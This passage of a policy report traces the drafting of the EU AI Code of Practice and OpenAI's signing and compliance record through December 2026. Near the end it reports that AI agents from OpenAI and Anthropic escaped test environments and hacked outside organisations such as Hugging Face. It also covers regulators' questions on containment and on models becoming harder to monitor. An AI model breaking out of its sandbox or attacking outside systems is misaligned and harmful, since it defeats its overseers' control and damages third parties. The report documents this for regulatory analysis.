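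The threat not to sign may have mattered more. Meta had made it in February, and Google had also cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told the two groups that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". This was one anonymous participant's opinion, but it is consistent with public statements by Virkkunen, the politician responsible for the Code. At the Paris AI summit in February, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code and a month before the third draft, Virkkunen responded to their main complaint by promising that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta still refused to sign the final text.

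The US government supported the companies. Vice President JD Vance warned at the same summit that EU regulation could "kill" the technology, and that month the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to taxes or fines on large technology companies. In a letter to the Commission in late April, the US Mission to the EU called the Code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

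The letter came too late to explain the third draft. By then the chairs had already dropped the KPIs and moved discrimination. It could have influenced the later changes to security and third-party datasets, but over the same months the chairs tightened the copyright rules on piracy sites, rights reservations, copied output and complaints. This counts against the argument that pressure drove the changes, because the companies pushed hardest on copyright. One person involved in the drafting said the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

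In their own explanation at the start of the third draft, the chairs wrote that they had been guided mainly by the provisions of the AI Act and had concentrated on clarifying and simplifying the text. They had received 336 written responses to the second draft and said the feedback had led to "substantial changes". They also listed the provider workshops and meetings with member states and the European Parliament as sources, but did not say which comments had led to which changes.

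No known public account by Bengio or any other chair fills this gap. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the people who wrote the final safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. At least one of them, Marietje Schaake, was openly sceptical of the case for lighter rules. She argued in an opinion article, which PYMNTS cited in its report on the Blueprint, that weaker AI regulation would strengthen US technology giants more than it would help smaller European companies.

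The limits of the Act explain some of the changes. It does not mention third-party datasets, so the chairs had a legal reason to drop that measure. The final copyright chapter states that interpreting copyright law is a matter for the courts, as the developers had insisted. But the chairs did not remove everything that lacked a basis in the law. The think tank Bruegel pointed to a provision that goes beyond EU copyright law, meant to keep websites that opt out of AI training from becoming harder to find in search results. The chairs only encouraged companies to follow it.

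Some of the changes also had support from outside the companies. The developers had asked the chairs to delete the duty to ensure "lawful access" to copyrighted works, and in the third draft the chairs replaced it with a ban on getting around paywalls and similar barriers. COMMUNIA, which represents users rather than AI companies, welcomed this because it thought the old wording could lead to conflicting interpretations of the law. Rights holders wanted stricter wording. Börsenverein's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme einer breiten Koalition von Urhebern, Künstlern und Rechteinhabern* (2025), a joint statement by a coalition of authors, artists and rights holders, reminded the chairs that the Act was meant to make developers take concrete steps to comply with copyright law. The stricter July wording suits them better than the March version did, although they lost the measure on third-party datasets.

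Pressure from companies probably helped make the Code lighter, mainly because the Commission needed them to sign it. The record is too thin to establish that this pressure caused any particular change, and nothing in it supports attributing a change to OpenAI.

Few participants were happy with the third draft. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the Code might merely legitimise what companies already did. Twelve European digital industry associations called the draft an encouraging "but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Participants agreed more about how the Code was changing. The Ada Lovelace Institute said in March that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft.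 Google welcomed the shift, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began".

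## What OpenAI has done since signing

On 11 July 2025, the day after the chairs' final text came out, OpenAI said it intended to sign the Code. It published its safety framework and its first training-data summaries between May and July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. By December 2026, the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

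### The announcement

OpenAI's one condition was that the AI Board approve "the current version" of the text in its adequacy assessment. The Board and the Commission did so on 1 August 2025. OpenAI gave up little by setting this condition, because the Code would have had no legal value without that approval. The condition may have discouraged member states from asking for stricter wording, since changing the text could have lost OpenAI's signature.

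Much of the announcement was about building AI in Europe. OpenAI wrote that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" there and that it was time to "flip the script" in favour of innovators and builders. On the same day it launched a European campaign offering governments help with data centres, ChatGPT in schools and funds for start-ups. It had also expressed interest in joining the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites.

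The post calls for the EU to assess how its rules affect the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data". That was probably a reference to copyright, which the post does not mention explicitly, although data protection law also limits what developers can train on.

OpenAI also claimed some credit for the Code, saying its own safety practices had been "instrumental" in setting industry standards and in "informing the development of a workable Code of Practice". It listed practices including the Preparedness Framework (its internal rules for handling severe risks), the system cards it publishes with major models, and its network of outside testers.

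There is some support for this. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared the third draft's safety measures with the published practices of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI. The chairs could therefore have drawn on OpenAI's documents, but they also had other companies' documents, and a similarity does not show which ones they used. The Code also requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess harmful manipulation, even though in April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

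### What the other developers decided

OpenAI was the first American company to say it would sign, after the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic followed on 21 July and Google on 30 July. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. OpenAI raised no such objections in its announcement.

On 18 July, Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. OpenAI signed all three chapters, although it could have left out the copyright chapter as xAI did.

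OpenAI signed the code early, but signing was not unusual. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI as signatories and said that most companies that matter had signed.

### The letter to California

A month later, OpenAI cited its signature in an American debate. California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not name the bill, but asked California to consider developers compliant with its rules if they did either of two things:

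- signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code; or
- made a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks.

Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate rules, and that national bodies, unlike a state, could run tests that require classified knowledge. He also warned that inconsistent state laws would help Chinese competitors, and asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear.

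The letter said OpenAI had announced "last week" that it intended to sign the code, although the announcement came a month before the letter. A day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote in its post on the letter that it had signed the code.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack critique, called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" (choosing the most convenient regulator). It argued that OpenAI was presenting a way around SB 53 as harmonisation.

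The criticism is largely fair, although the two sets of rules overlap and a company gains little from describing the same tests twice. Lehane asked California to accept a signature on the Code, which is a promise to follow it, not proof that a company does. California could not have enforced that promise, and most of the documents the Code requires go to the AI Office in Brussels. The alternative, an agreement with CAISI, was weaker still, because such agreements are voluntary and a company could have met the proposed test without signing the Code.

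Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 without an exemption for signatories of the Code. OpenAI now uses one public document to address both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so the duplication it warned about has turned out to be manageable, at least for a company of its size.

### Safety and security

That document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's safety framework under the California law. For the EU, it is the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which the Code requires signatories to write and give to the AI Office.

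In July 2026 OpenAI listed the subjects that its frameworks cover. They correspond closely to the commitments that Samwald and colleagues set out in the safety chapter:

| Subject OpenAI lists | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify systemic risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable |
| Safeguards | Reduce the risks to an acceptable level |
| Model reporting | Give the AI Office a safety report on each model |
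| Security | Protect models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| Incident response | Track serious incidents and report them |
| External expert input | Use independent external evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Ongoing updates | Check the framework at least every 12 months |

OpenAI clearly wrote the framework with the Code in mind. Outsiders cannot tell from the matching subjects whether OpenAI's tests are thorough enough or its security strong enough. Only the AI Office can find that out, from the full documents.

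OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law.

The public version of the framework appeared almost ten months after the legal duties began. This may not have been a breach, because the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office the full version earlier.

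OpenAI also cooperated before the AI Office could compel it to. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while EU officials were still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

### Transparency and copyright

OpenAI's conduct under the other two chapters is harder to judge. Signatories must keep the standard documentation form for each model for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but they do not have to publish it. OpenAI publishes system cards and other model documentation, but these do not show whether its forms are complete.

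Article 53 of the Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission published a mandatory template for it in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duty took effect.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of their new models. All three had given only short descriptions, which did "not remotely resemble" the detail the template requires. For OpenAI, the think tank cited GPT-5's system card. This is the clearest published evidence that OpenAI fell short of a duty under the Act, but it covers only the training-data summary, not whether OpenAI kept its promises under the Code.

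OpenAI later began using the template. In July 2026 Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries, had found them for eleven models from seven providers, including one OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. The current version of *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after that model's release. Both dates fall in the last week before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. All three summaries list OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the provider.

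Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection rights. The template limits their usefulness for this because companies report the amount of data in broad size bands. Maynard points out that the Commission deliberately kept the detail low to protect trade secrets. An author can't use such a summary to find out whether a company trained on a particular book.

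Even less public information is available on how OpenAI has applied the copyright chapter. The Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and OpenAI is not known to have done so. Rights holders therefore have no document they can use to check how OpenAI treats rights reservations beyond robots.txt or what safeguards it uses against infringing output.

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI described its compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), but did not fill this gap. It said it had "contributed to and endorsed" the Code, which it described as a shared framework for "transparency, safety, and security". It left out copyright, although it had signed that chapter too. The statement devotes more space to cybersecurity and to a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI may still be following the copyright chapter, but it has published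 almost no evidence of this.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, so OpenAI's signature could reduce any fine it receives.

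The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they showed that the office expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

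*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. OpenAI was very probably one of them. Virkkunen later said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

By then the AI Office had a more specific reason to question OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. EU officials said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. OpenAI also filed a formal report about a separate incident involving a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* described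 the filing as the first serious incident report since enforcement began.

Both companies voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

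These questions touch several of the promises OpenAI made when it signed:

- **Risk assessment.** Loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the four risks that signatories must always assess.
- **Security.** Signatories must protect their models throughout development and use. Virkkunen said the AI Office was asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **External evaluation and monitoring.** The AI Office asked about outside testing and about how companies monitor the use of their models.
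- **Incident reporting.** A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it learns that its model was involved.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

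The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory. The agents did reach real systems, but an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models involved were already on sale in the EU, because OpenAI's duties for them would already have begun.

The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including its development, so OpenAI has promised more than it might be required to do under the exemption. This promise is of limited use to the Commission, which can fine a company for breaking the Act but not merely for breaking a voluntary promise.

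*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the law. If this is right, the AI Office could depend on companies' goodwill to learn about some of the most serious failures in testing.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

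Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).
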